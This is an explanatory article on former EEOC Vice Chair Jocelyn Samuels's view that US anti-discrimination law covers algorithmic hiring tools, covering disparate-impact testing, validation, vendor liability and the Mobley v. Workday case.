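# Jocelyn Samuels on applying Title VII, the ADA and the ADEA to algorithmic hiring tools

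## Who Jocelyn Samuels is and why she says existing law covers hiring algorithms

Jocelyn Samuels is an American civil rights lawyer. From January 2021 to January 2025 she was Vice Chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. Algorithmic hiring tools spread while she was there. These are software, with or without machine learning, that targets job advertisements or screens, scores or ranks applicants. Some read CVs, while others scan applicants' social media posts or analyse their eye contact and tone of voice in a recorded interview. In January 2023 the EEOC's chair cited a survey that found nearly one in four medium-sized American employers used automation or AI in hiring. Samuels argued that discrimination laws written decades earlier already cover these tools.

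### Career and dismissal

According to *The Trump Administration Continues to Attack the Rights of Federal Workers* (Feldblum, 2026), Samuels joined the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in 2009 and led it as Acting Assistant Attorney General from 2013 to 2014. She then ran the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services until January 2017, and later a research institute on sexual and gender minorities at the UCLA School of Law. President Trump nominated her to the EEOC in 2020, and she took her seat that October. President Biden made her Vice Chair on 20 January 2021, and that July the Senate confirmed her to a second term due to end in 2026.

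Trump fired Samuels on 27 January 2025, along with Charlotte Burrows, the Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* that no president had dismissed EEOC commissioners before the end of their terms until then. Samuels sued on 9 April 2025 in the federal district court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Democratic EEOC Commissioner Samuels Sues Trump Over Firing* (2025) described the case as a possible test of whether the heads of independent agencies have any protection from being fired at will. She dropped it on 6 July 2026, a week after the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove such officials without cause. The ruling left her, in words HR Dive quoted, "without a viable path forward."

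Samuels's seat on the EEOC is still empty. In November 2026 Trump nominated Matt Zandi, a Justice Department official, to fill it. The commission normally has five members but had only three, two Republicans and one Democrat, according to Olson (2026) in *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat*.

### The agency and the three statutes

Congress created the EEOC in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Workers and job applicants who believe an employer has discriminated against them file a charge with the agency, which investigates, tries to broker a settlement and can take a private employer to court. It enforces several statutes, and three of them matter most for hiring software:

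- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects people from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since a Supreme Court decision of 2020, "sex" has included sexual orientation and gender identity.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) protects qualified people with disabilities. It also entitles them to reasonable accommodation, a change to the hiring process or the job that lets them compete or work on equal terms.
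- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over.

Title VII forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, and it is unlawful unless the employer can justify the practice.

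The EEOC can make only procedural rules under Title VII, a limit that Commissioner Brittany Panuccio invoked in January 2026 when the agency withdrew its harassment guidance. So its publications on Title VII and AI are mostly limited to technical assistance, which explains existing law but is not binding. If the 1964 statute did not cover hiring software, the EEOC could not extend it by regulation, and Congress would have to act.

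### Her statements on AI

Samuels's name comes up fairly often in this debate, but she has said relatively little about AI in public, and the quality of the record varies.

In May 2022 she gave a podcast interview at a seminar run by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. According to the firm's description, she discussed the EEOC's initiative on AI fairness and how employers could stay within the law. The firm has published no transcript, and the description shows little more than that she addressed the subject.

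The best source is her opening statement at the EEOC's public hearing on 31 January 2023, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). It runs from 4:38 to 8:47 in an unofficial, machine-generated transcript. Some names are garbled (one commissioner becomes "Sunderland"), but her remarks are clear enough to quote.

Four weeks later, on 28 February 2023, she spoke at a conference in Washington held by SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, whose news report quotes her directly in several places. The last item is a keynote interview in New York on 11 April 2024, which the law firm Jackson Lewis paraphrased in *EEOC VC Samuels’ Keynote at Workplace Horizons Addresses PWFA, AI, Muldrow*. The article does not quote her directly on AI. The firm notes that she spoke on her own behalf except when explaining official EEOC policy.

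Since her dismissal, she seems to have said nothing about AI under her own name. She is Vice President of EEO Leaders, a volunteer group of former officials that she described to HR Dive as a "counterweight" to the present EEOC, but she discussed other subjects in that interview, and her September 2026 article with Chai Feldblum is about complaints by federal employees. In a statement on 1 July 2026, however, the group called disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems put up unjustified barriers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Samuels probably holds a similar view, given her office in the group, but a group statement is weaker evidence of her views than the 2023 hearing.

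### The coverage argument

Samuels never laid out her argument step by step, but her statements together contain two premises. The first is that the statutes regulate employment decisions, whatever instrument an employer uses to make them. The second is that a tool that screens or ranks applicants is a selection procedure, meaning any test, requirement or method an employer uses to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. It follows that employers' existing duties for selection procedures also apply to the software.

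The wording of the statutes solidly supports the claim about instruments, because neither Title VII nor the ADA specifies who or what must sort the applicants. Title VII bars an employer from classifying applicants "in any way which would deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of a protected characteristic, and ranking people by score is a way of classifying them. The ADA covers "employment tests or other selection criteria" that screen out people with disabilities.

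At the 2023 hearing, Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St Louis, described a case from her early career as a civil rights lawyer. She had worked on a suit against a temporary employment agency that sent only white workers when a client wanted a white receptionist. Today, Kim said, the client would not have to state the preference, because matching software could pick it up from the client's past hiring decisions. The applicants who never get sent are in the same position either way, so it would be odd if the law protected them only when a person made the selection.

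The main authority for the claim that screening software is a selection procedure is the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 to set out how employers should measure adverse impact and validate a test. Samuels told the hearing that much in them "remains relevant and useful today." They define a selection procedure as "any measure, combination of measures, or procedure" that serves as a basis for an employment decision. Their examples range from pencil-and-paper tests to casual interviews and unscored application forms, so the definition surely covers a program that scores CVs.

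The argument that existing duties carry over to hiring software is weaker in some cases. Under the Guidelines, recruitment practices are not selection procedures, so the Guidelines don't cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement, although Title VII itself may still apply. They also don't cover age or disability discrimination, so those claims depend on the ADEA and the ADA. The ADEA's counterpart to the Title VII clause on classifying people mentions employees but not applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh in 2019, therefore concluded that rejected applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Older applicants in those circuits can still sue for intentional discrimination. The limit on disparate-impact claims is not specific to software, since it applies to paper tests too.

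The EEOC took the same general position as Samuels. On 4 April 2024, a week before her keynote, it joined other federal bodies in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which states that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices."

### Familiar standards, unfamiliar facts

In the half of her remarks that people tend to cite, Samuels told the hearing that "the concepts and legal standards are familiar" because they rest on principles that have governed employers for decades. She gave the example of disparate impact. If a criterion disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that it is job related and consistent with business necessity.

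She immediately added that "we have a lot to learn" about how employers use AI, how the legal standards apply to it and how to prevent discrimination. She then asked the witnesses how employers can make sure that training data is unbiased and representative, and how anyone can track, apart from the data, whether an employer is using an algorithm in a non-discriminatory way. She also asked how employers and vendors, the companies that build or sell the tools, can work together to design discrimination out, and how the EEOC should evaluate systems that use so much data and such complex inferences that their own designers cannot explain them. Another question was whether recruitment, screening and the monitoring of employees call for different considerations. She did not answer these questions, and it would be a mistake to cite them as her positions.

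The two halves are consistent, because a rule can clearly apply to something even when it is unclear what the rule requires of it. A court can be certain that a building code covers a new kind of tower and still need engineers to determine whether the tower complies. Kim made much the same distinction in her testimony, saying that Title VII "undoubtedly applies" to the new forms of discrimination, but that doctrine developed with human decision makers in mind may need clarifying.

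Still, the word "familiar" fits unexplainable systems somewhat less well. An employer must show that a criterion is job related, and with a typing test or a degree requirement, everyone at least knows what the criterion is. If nobody can say what a score is based on, the employer has the same duty but may not be able to meet it in the usual way. Samuels raised this difficulty herself. Her argument shows that the employer is responsible for the tool, but it leaves open what would count as an adequate justification.

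Samuels also told the hearing that the EEOC was excited about AI's benefits, which could include better efficiency and precision "and even non-discrimination in employment decisions." By including the last of these, she conceded that a well-made tool might treat applicants more fairly than the people it replaces. At the SHRM conference she praised technology for streamlining hiring and letting employers consider thousands of applicants. "Technology is not the villain," she said, so long as employers use it without violating the discrimination laws. According to Jackson Lewis, she warned in 2024 that the tools are only as good as the data employers train them on.

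### Agreement across party lines

The view that existing law covers hiring algorithms had support from both parties in 2023. Andrea Lucas, a Republican appointee who now chairs the EEOC, said at the same hearing that existing civil rights laws such as Title VII "already provide robust protections against discrimination in the workplace," provided the agency used them fully and took "a fresh look at underused provisions." She was concerned about over-regulating, but she said the laws had worked for new technologies before and hoped they would be applied to AI in the same way.

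Keith Sonderling, the other Republican on the commission, was much more critical of the proceedings. He complained that none of the twelve witnesses had ever designed, built, sold or bought a workplace AI tool, and he wanted any further EEOC action on AI to go through public comment. These were objections to how the agency was working, and he too called employers "ultimately responsible" to the EEOC for unlawful uses of these tools, which makes sense only if the law covers them.

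This agreement supports only limited conclusions. Lucas endorsed Title VII in general terms, and someone can believe that the statute covers hiring software while caring mainly about its ban on intentional discrimination. Samuels's example was disparate impact, the part of the law that the federal government has since stopped enforcing, with Lucas as chair of the EEOC.

### The RIVMAN checklist

In the 2024 keynote Samuels turned the argument into advice. She gave employers an acronym, RIVMAN, as a general guide to using AI, which Jackson Lewis describes as "not necessarily complete":

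- **R**ecord keeping: monitor how the tool is trained, so as to find and fix problems.
- **I**mpact: find out what effect the tool has on different groups.
- **V**alidity: run validation analyses.
- **M**ultiple models: compare models, and choose the one with the least disparate impact or the most valid results.
- **A**ccountability: expect that vendor and employer may both be responsible.
- **N**otice: tell applicants and employees about the tool, in particular so that people with disabilities can ask for accommodation.

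Most of these items would have made sense to a personnel manager giving a written test in 1980, as one would expect if the old duties carry over. But the statutes require only some of the six, and the rest are steps that Samuels, a former enforcer, thought prudent. Employers have had to keep hiring records for decades, whereas no general federal rule requires them to tell every applicant that software will evaluate the application. Some states do require such notice, as SHRM pointed out in its report on her 2023 talk.

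## Disparate impact: how a screening tool is tested and justified

Disparate impact entered Title VII through the courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that demanded a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs, without showing that either had much to do with performing them. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now runs in this order:

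1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows business necessity: the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

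When Samuels stated the rule in her opening remarks at the EEOC's January 2023 hearing, she ended with business necessity and did not mention alternatives. The omission probably means little, since commissioners had three minutes each and she later questioned a witness about alternatives at some length. On the harder points, she mostly asked open questions like that one, and the answers are the witnesses' own.

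### Measuring the disparity

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a technical assistance document issued that May, explained how to measure a disparity. The chair approved it. Commissioners do not vote on such documents, as Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray point out in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, so it is not a record of Samuels's views. The agency later deleted its guidance on the subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. It now also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, one source of the method, but it cannot delete the court decisions that are the other source.

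A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. Under the four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as substantially different. Suppose a tool that scores CVs passes 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 200 men (50%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's (0.30 / 0.50), so the two rates count as substantially different.

A statistical test compares the observed gap with what chance alone might produce if the tool were equally likely to pass women and men. Overall, 160 of the 400 applicants passed, or 40%, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.049. The observed gap of 0.20 is about 4.1 times that. Courts have tended to regard a gap of more than two or three standard errors as hard to explain by chance, so this tool fails on both measures.

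Now take a second model, nearly as accurate, that passes 88 of the women and the same 100 men. Its ratio is 0.88 and its gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so neither measure flags it. With other numbers of applicants, however, the two measures come apart, because the four-fifths rule takes no account of how many people applied:

| Model and pool | Women passed | Men passed | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
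|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| First model, small pool | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Second model | 88 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Second model, large pool | 880 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.88 | 3.8 |

The last row is a problem for a large employer because the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule despite strong statistical evidence of a disparity. The EEOC warned in 2023 that smaller differences may indicate adverse impact when a procedure makes many selections, as hiring software usually does, or when the employer has discouraged a group from applying. It called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and said it might not accept compliance as proof that a tool is lawful. It therefore suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance.

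The applicant must also trace the disparity to a particular practice. Samuels told Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents employees, that the law requires plaintiffs to identify the component responsible unless the components are "not capable of separation for analysis." She asked him how that works when thousands of pieces of data go into a prediction. Klein called it "a very challenging problem," but his answer was mostly about a different difficulty, distinguishing the effect of AI from the effects of the other steps in a hiring process.

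The statutory exception Samuels quoted helps more with a model's inputs than with the chain of hiring steps. An applicant who cannot separate the inputs can ask the court to treat the whole model as one practice, and then the pass rates may be enough. But they have to be the pass rates for the step where the software was used, and applicants don't have those figures.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a suit by rejected applicants against the maker of a widely used hiring platform, shows how much depends on how the challenged practice is defined. In May 2025 the court found that Derek Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday answered that the applicants are challenging three features, which two companies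 built and trained on different data, and which each customer switches on and configures for itself. If the judge agrees, the single practice the applicants allege could be treated as thousands of separate ones.

These calculations require knowing which applicants belong to which group. Samuels asked ReNika Moore, who directs the racial justice programme at the American Civil Liberties Union, whether to collect more demographic data or whether that was "too risky" even in the interest of fairness. Samuels noted that Meta had said missing data hampered its efforts to evaluate the impact of its own systems. Moore thought collecting the data was critical. A system can still infer race from postcodes or college education after race is deleted from it, and without the data nobody can see that happening.

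Some companies are reluctant to test their hiring tools for disparate impact. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked with a vendor, told Samuels that vendors test for little beyond what official guidelines cover because they fear that someone will later demand the results. Commissioner Andrea Lucas had seen the same reluctance among clients she advised, who worried that a disparate-impact analysis would reveal something inconvenient. A company that doesn't test can still be liable, because such a claim does not depend on intent, but applicants will find it harder to discover that they have one.

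### Correlation and validation

An employer whose tool produces a disparity will usually try to justify the tool by validating it. The Uniform Guidelines accept several kinds of evidence. A criterion-related study compares scores with a measure of job performance, such as output or supervisors' ratings. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires. The Guidelines do not accept a vendor's reputation or promotional literature as evidence of validity.

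Machine learning fits most naturally under criterion-related validity, since training a model means finding whatever correlates with an outcome. Samuels asked law professor Pauline Kim to explain the difference between correlation and substantive validity and what the Guidelines require. Kim said there was some ambiguity. Some people have suggested that a robust correlation between the tool's score and a job outcome is enough, even if nobody understands what produces it.

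Kim disagreed and gave a good example. A tool might accurately predict who will stay in a job for a long time or avoid breaks in employment, but do so by marking down women of childbearing age and people with disabilities. They are more likely to take breaks, though they can do the work well. She wanted the EEOC to make clear that the employer must show that a tool measures job-related skills. Samuels restated this as a requirement of "causation beyond correlation" and attributed it to Kim without endorsing it.

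The text of the Guidelines partly supports each side. They usually require a criterion-related study to show statistical significance at the 0.05 level. That threshold is reasonable for a single test designed for the job, but a program that checks 1,000 irrelevant variables will find about 50 that meet it by chance. However, the Guidelines also require the outcome to represent important parts of the job, so a correlation with something merely convenient to measure should not be enough.

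Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, went further than Kim by asking for research showing that the data has a causal influence on the outcome. This would be a new requirement, since psychologists validated paper tests for decades without proving that a high score causes good work. It's hard to describe a causal standard for software as one of the "familiar" standards Samuels relied on. Kim's proposal is closer to existing practice.

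In her written testimony, Kim also described a weakness in the data, which is that employers see how people perform only if they hire them. If a model wrongly ranks a group low, it will keep the group's members out, and the employer will never get the evidence needed to correct it. Such a model can look accurate in a validation study because the people it misjudged are missing from the data.

Samuels also asked about off-the-shelf tools. Nancy Tippins, an industrial and organisational psychologist, replied that nobody can assume a test validated for one job will work for another. The employer needs an analysis of what the new job requires, and then a study relating scores to performance in it. Samuels said she suspected that vendors were not doing this, and Tippins answered that some do and some don't.

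### Choosing between models

Even if the employer in the example validates its first model, the applicant can still point to the second, which passes 28 more women and is only slightly less accurate. Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. In its 2023 document, the EEOC applied this idea to software. It said that developing an algorithm may produce several comparably effective versions, and that an employer may be liable if it fails to adopt a less discriminatory version considered during development.

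The "multiple models" item in Samuels's RIVMAN checklist addresses the same issue. As Jackson Lewis reported it, choosing the model with either the least disparate impact or the most valid results is enough, but in the example these are different models. Under the Guidelines, validity comes first, and disparate impact decides between models that are nearly equal in validity.

At the hearing, Samuels had asked Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist whom the machine-generated transcript calls "Professor McGovern," whether comparing alternative models ought to be a standard part of validation. She cited his article on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can perform about equally well on the same task. Raghavan explained that a developer typically asks for the most accurate model and does not care which of several near-equals comes back. One model might be 90% accurate with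 very large disparities in selection rates, and another 89.5% accurate with much smaller ones. The developer can instead specify both high accuracy and small disparities as objectives, which in a sense automates the search for less discriminatory alternatives.

His percentages were illustrative, but he said that research and his conversations with developers suggested that developers had plenty of room to adjust their tools in practice. He believed the search could become standard, at some extra cost to developers, and that the EEOC might encourage it.

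The second model is half a percentage point less accurate, which means two more wrong predictions across 400 applicants. Since it also passes 28 more women, most people would call the models comparable. It passes 28 more people overall, and an employer might object to the cost of interviewing them. The employer could instead pass only 160 people in the second model's proportions, roughly 75 women and 85 men, and the ratio would still be 0.88.

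What an applicant must prove is less clear when nobody has built the alternative model. Kim wrote that there are potentially infinite models for a given application and that it is uncertain how plaintiffs can show a better one. The statute also refers to an alternative the employer "refuses to adopt." An employer can hardly refuse a model that its vendor discarded without mentioning it, and a developer that never searched for alternatives will have none to disclose. Kim urged the EEOC to issue guidance on employers' duty to explore alternatives. The 2023 document covered only versions considered during development. Raghavan's methods may help applicants, because an expert with access to the training data could run the search that the developer skipped.

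### Using protected characteristics to remove bias

Reducing a gap between women and men requires designers to consider sex while building the model. Samuels observed that Kim thought this "both imperative and lawful" and asked her to explain why, and what the lawful approaches were. Kim replied that designers need the information to find the source of a disparity, which might be unrepresentative data, poor-quality data or a biased feature. She said that if people came to believe that considering race anywhere in the process was illegal, those best placed to fix these systems would stop trying. In her opening testimony, she had argued that such work is not disparate treatment, because no decision about an individual worker depends on a protected characteristic.

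Lucas was uneasy about developers building demographics into an algorithm. She did not object to audits as such, and compared them to mass layoffs, where an employer makes a first round of decisions and someone else then checks the demographics. But she cared about the "very bright line" between the decision maker and the auditor. If an algorithm includes demographics, the same system decides and audits, and she did not see how to remove the information about who belongs to which group. Kim thought many uses of race in model building, such as checking whether errors fall mainly on one group, do not cross the line. She conceded, though, that there is "a difficult gray area" where developers use protected characteristics to develop the predictions themselves.

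Lucas's concern has a basis in the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court said that before taking such a step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The EEOC's document stated that an employer developing a tool can generally change it to reduce a disparity. Paretti and colleagues advised employers to involve counsel first, since a change may raise both disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims.

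In the worked example, an employer that keeps the first model and adds points to women's scores is breaking the law. An employer that compares two finished models and uses the second for everybody faces much less legal risk, at least if it decides before anyone has applied. Training a model to shrink the gap falls between these cases, because an applicant's sex need not enter her score but sex helped to shape the formula. Unfortunately, this is also Raghavan's technique, so the most practical way to find a less discriminatory alternative remains legally unsettled.

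### Age

Samuels has said almost nothing about age and AI. She did not mention it in her opening statement or her questions to the first two panels, although Moore had asked the EEOC for guidance under the ADEA and, shortly before Samuels's second turn to ask questions, another witness had called age discrimination in hiring "under enforced and underappreciated." The technical assistance of May 2023 did not cover age either. The claim that existing law is sufficient is weakest for age, and Samuels has not offered a worked-out defence of it.

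The ADEA does cover software designed to reject older people. Creel and Rynarzewska report in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that the EEOC's first lawsuit over AI in hiring accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using a tool that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The company settled in 2023. Such a case doesn't require statistics about the effects of neutral criteria, because the alleged criterion is age itself.

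Disparate impact claims are harder to win under the ADEA. The Supreme Court allowed them in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age," which is easier than proving business necessity. The city had given proportionately larger raises to junior police officers to match salaries in nearby towns, and the Court found that reasonable even though older officers lost out. The employer has to prove the defence, as the Court held in 2008, but it need not show that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The argument about model choice is therefore much weaker for age claims. If the groups in the worked example were applicants over and under 40, the existence of the second model would not by itself defeat the employer's defence.

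Job applicants in the Eleventh and Seventh Circuits cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. In the Eleventh Circuit's case, *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), Richard Villarreal applied online to the tobacco company at the age of 49. The company had told the contractors who screened applications to look for people two or three years out of college and avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. In the Seventh Circuit's case, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a post limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. A program could apply either rule to thousands of CVs in a moment.

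Both courts, sitting in full, relied on the fact that the ADEA's clause on classifying people does not mention applicants. The words "any individual" in that clause could be read broadly, but the clause also refers to a person's "status as an employee," and in 1972 Congress added applicants to the matching clause of Title VII but not to the ADEA's. The Act's purpose supports covering applicants, as Congress passed it largely because older people were struggling to get hired.

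In the newest ruling on the question, *Mobley*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California held on 6 March 2026 that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the ADEA to cover applicants. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reported. Workday also argued that *Rabin*, a 2017 decision of the same court in favour of applicants, was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Lin found that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, and that the EEOC's long-standing view was persuasive in any case. AARP, which represents older Americans, had filed a brief defending *Rabin*.

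Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, called Workday's arguments "sketchy" and thought the order changed little. That seems too dismissive, because two full appeals courts have reached the result Workday wanted. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, has yet to rule in the case. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation," according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

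State law may fill part of the gap. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute, including age claims, to proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, that reasoning did not depend on where the rejected applicant lives.

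More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim in *Mobley*, but their claim may still fail for lack of evidence. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data Workday and others produced in the case doesn't record it. Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

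## Who answers for a bought tool, and what applicants with disabilities are owed

Many employers buy their hiring software, often from vendors that know far more about it than they do. In her April 2024 keynote, Samuels warned that vendors and employers "may both face responsibility" for a discriminatory tool, in Jackson Lewis's paraphrase. The law on employers' liability is fairly settled. Whether vendors are also liable is the central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, and so far one trial judge has ruled on it, at an early stage of the case.

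### Why a vendor's assurance does not protect the employer

The statutes forbid an employer to refuse to hire people on prohibited grounds, and an employer that rejects applicants because of a score has refused to hire them, whoever produced the score. A contract may let the employer recover its losses from the vendor, but the applicant still has a claim against the employer. The EEOC applied this reasoning to disability in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) and to Title VII in its May 2023 document. If an applicant tells the vendor running a test that a medical condition makes the test hard to take, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably responsible even if it never heard about the problem.

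Vendors' assurances also tend to cover less than they seem to. According to the 2022 document, when a vendor calls a tool "bias-free", it typically means that someone has taken steps to prevent disparate impact by race, sex and similar characteristics, for instance by comparing groups' average results and adjusting the tool. Even if the claim is true, an employer could learn nothing from it about bias against applicants with disabilities.

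A claim that a tool is valid needs the same care. Computer scientist Manish Raghavan told the EEOC's 2023 hearing that a model trained mostly on one group's applicants will tend to judge that group more accurately than others. Developers commonly report validity for all applicants combined and less often for each group, so their reports may not show this difference in accuracy.

Validity also depends on the job, as Nancy Tippins told Samuels when asked about off-the-shelf products. Even if a vendor honestly reports that its test predicts who will do well in sales, a firm hiring bookkeepers has no evidence that the test works for that job. Adam Klein, the employees' lawyer, told the hearing that AI systems skip the analysis of what a job requires and look for correlations that may or may not be relevant to it.

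The simplest case is an employer that sets the screening rule itself rather than relying on a vendor's judgement. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its own application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company settled in August 2023 for $365,000. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC Argues Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Tools Are Subject To Title VII* (2024) points out that the technology in the complaint "had nothing to do with AI," although many people called it the agency's first AI hiring case.

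### Three routes to vendor liability

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has a finance degree and has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and that every one of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another was for a position whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard.

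In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked supporting facts, but allowed him to amend it. The new version offered three reasons why anti-discrimination law covers a software company:

- **Agent.** Title VII, the ADA and the ADEA all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. On this theory, Workday's customers handed it part of their hiring.
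- **Employment agency.** The statutes separately cover businesses that regularly procure workers for employers.
- **Indirect employer.** Some courts have held an organisation liable for discriminatory interference with a person's job at another company, if it had some peculiar control over that relationship.

On 9 April 2024 the EEOC (2024) filed a brief arguing that Mobley had plausibly alleged all three theories. It spent more pages on the employment agency theory than on the other two together. According to Government Executive's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit* (2024), the EEOC argued that the tools allegedly perform "precisely the same screening and referral functions as traditional employment agencies". According to Seyfarth Shaw, the EEOC also drew an analogy to federal tax rules, under which software can count as a tax preparer if it gives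 more than "mere mechanical assistance". The EEOC took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true.

The commissioners approved the brief three to two, with the Democrats in favour and the Republicans against. Samuels was one of the Democrats, so she evidently supported filing it, but the arguments are the agency's. At the keynote two days later, she was more cautious and did not say which theory would make a vendor liable. Both Republicans had accepted, as part of the bipartisan agreement of 2023, that the law covers employers' use of these tools, but neither would back this brief on vendors. Workday called the filing "inappropriately partisan."

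In July 2024, Lin (2024) accepted the agent theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party can be liable when an employer delegates a traditional function such as hiring to it. Deciding whom to reject and whom to advance is such a function, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software did this. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating the work to software from delegating it to a person going through CVs. This reasoning essentially extends Samuels's argument that the law regulates employment decisions whatever the instrument from the employer to the vendor.

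Workday replied that a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision ruled out such liability. Lin answered that the decision concerned individual supervisors, whom Congress had not meant to expose to lawsuits and whose employer could control them. She had also asked the company's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but sells it to customers who don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. This hypothetical is probably the best argument for the ruling, because nobody in it seems to be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor is liable as an agent.

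Lin also limited the theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections, because their products take no part in deciding whom to hire.

The judge dismissed the employment agency theory for good. To "procure" workers means to find them, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself before he dealt with Workday. She did not reach the indirect employer theory, since another theory was enough for the case to proceed. She also dismissed the federal claims of intentional discrimination, so the federal case is now about disparate impact.

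At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, and Mobley's may not describe how most employers work. Seyfarth Shaw objected that most vendors do not present their tools as making fully automated decisions, and that recruiters use considerable judgement about what to do with the recommendations. That objection is fair for tools that only add a note to a file, but less convincing for tools that rank applicants. Raghavan told the EEOC's hearing that a person on the second page of a recruitment platform's search results may never really get seen. When that happens, the ranking has in effect screened the person out, even if the recruiter makes every decision about the people on the first page.

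### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age claim go forward as a collective action, which people join by opting in. Bloomberg Government called the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar." Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this is the first of two steps, after which the parties gather evidence, the employer typically asks the court to break up the group, and the judge looks more closely.

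That July Lin extended the group to applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product, acquired later, with different algorithms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she left those questions for the second step, which the case has now reached.

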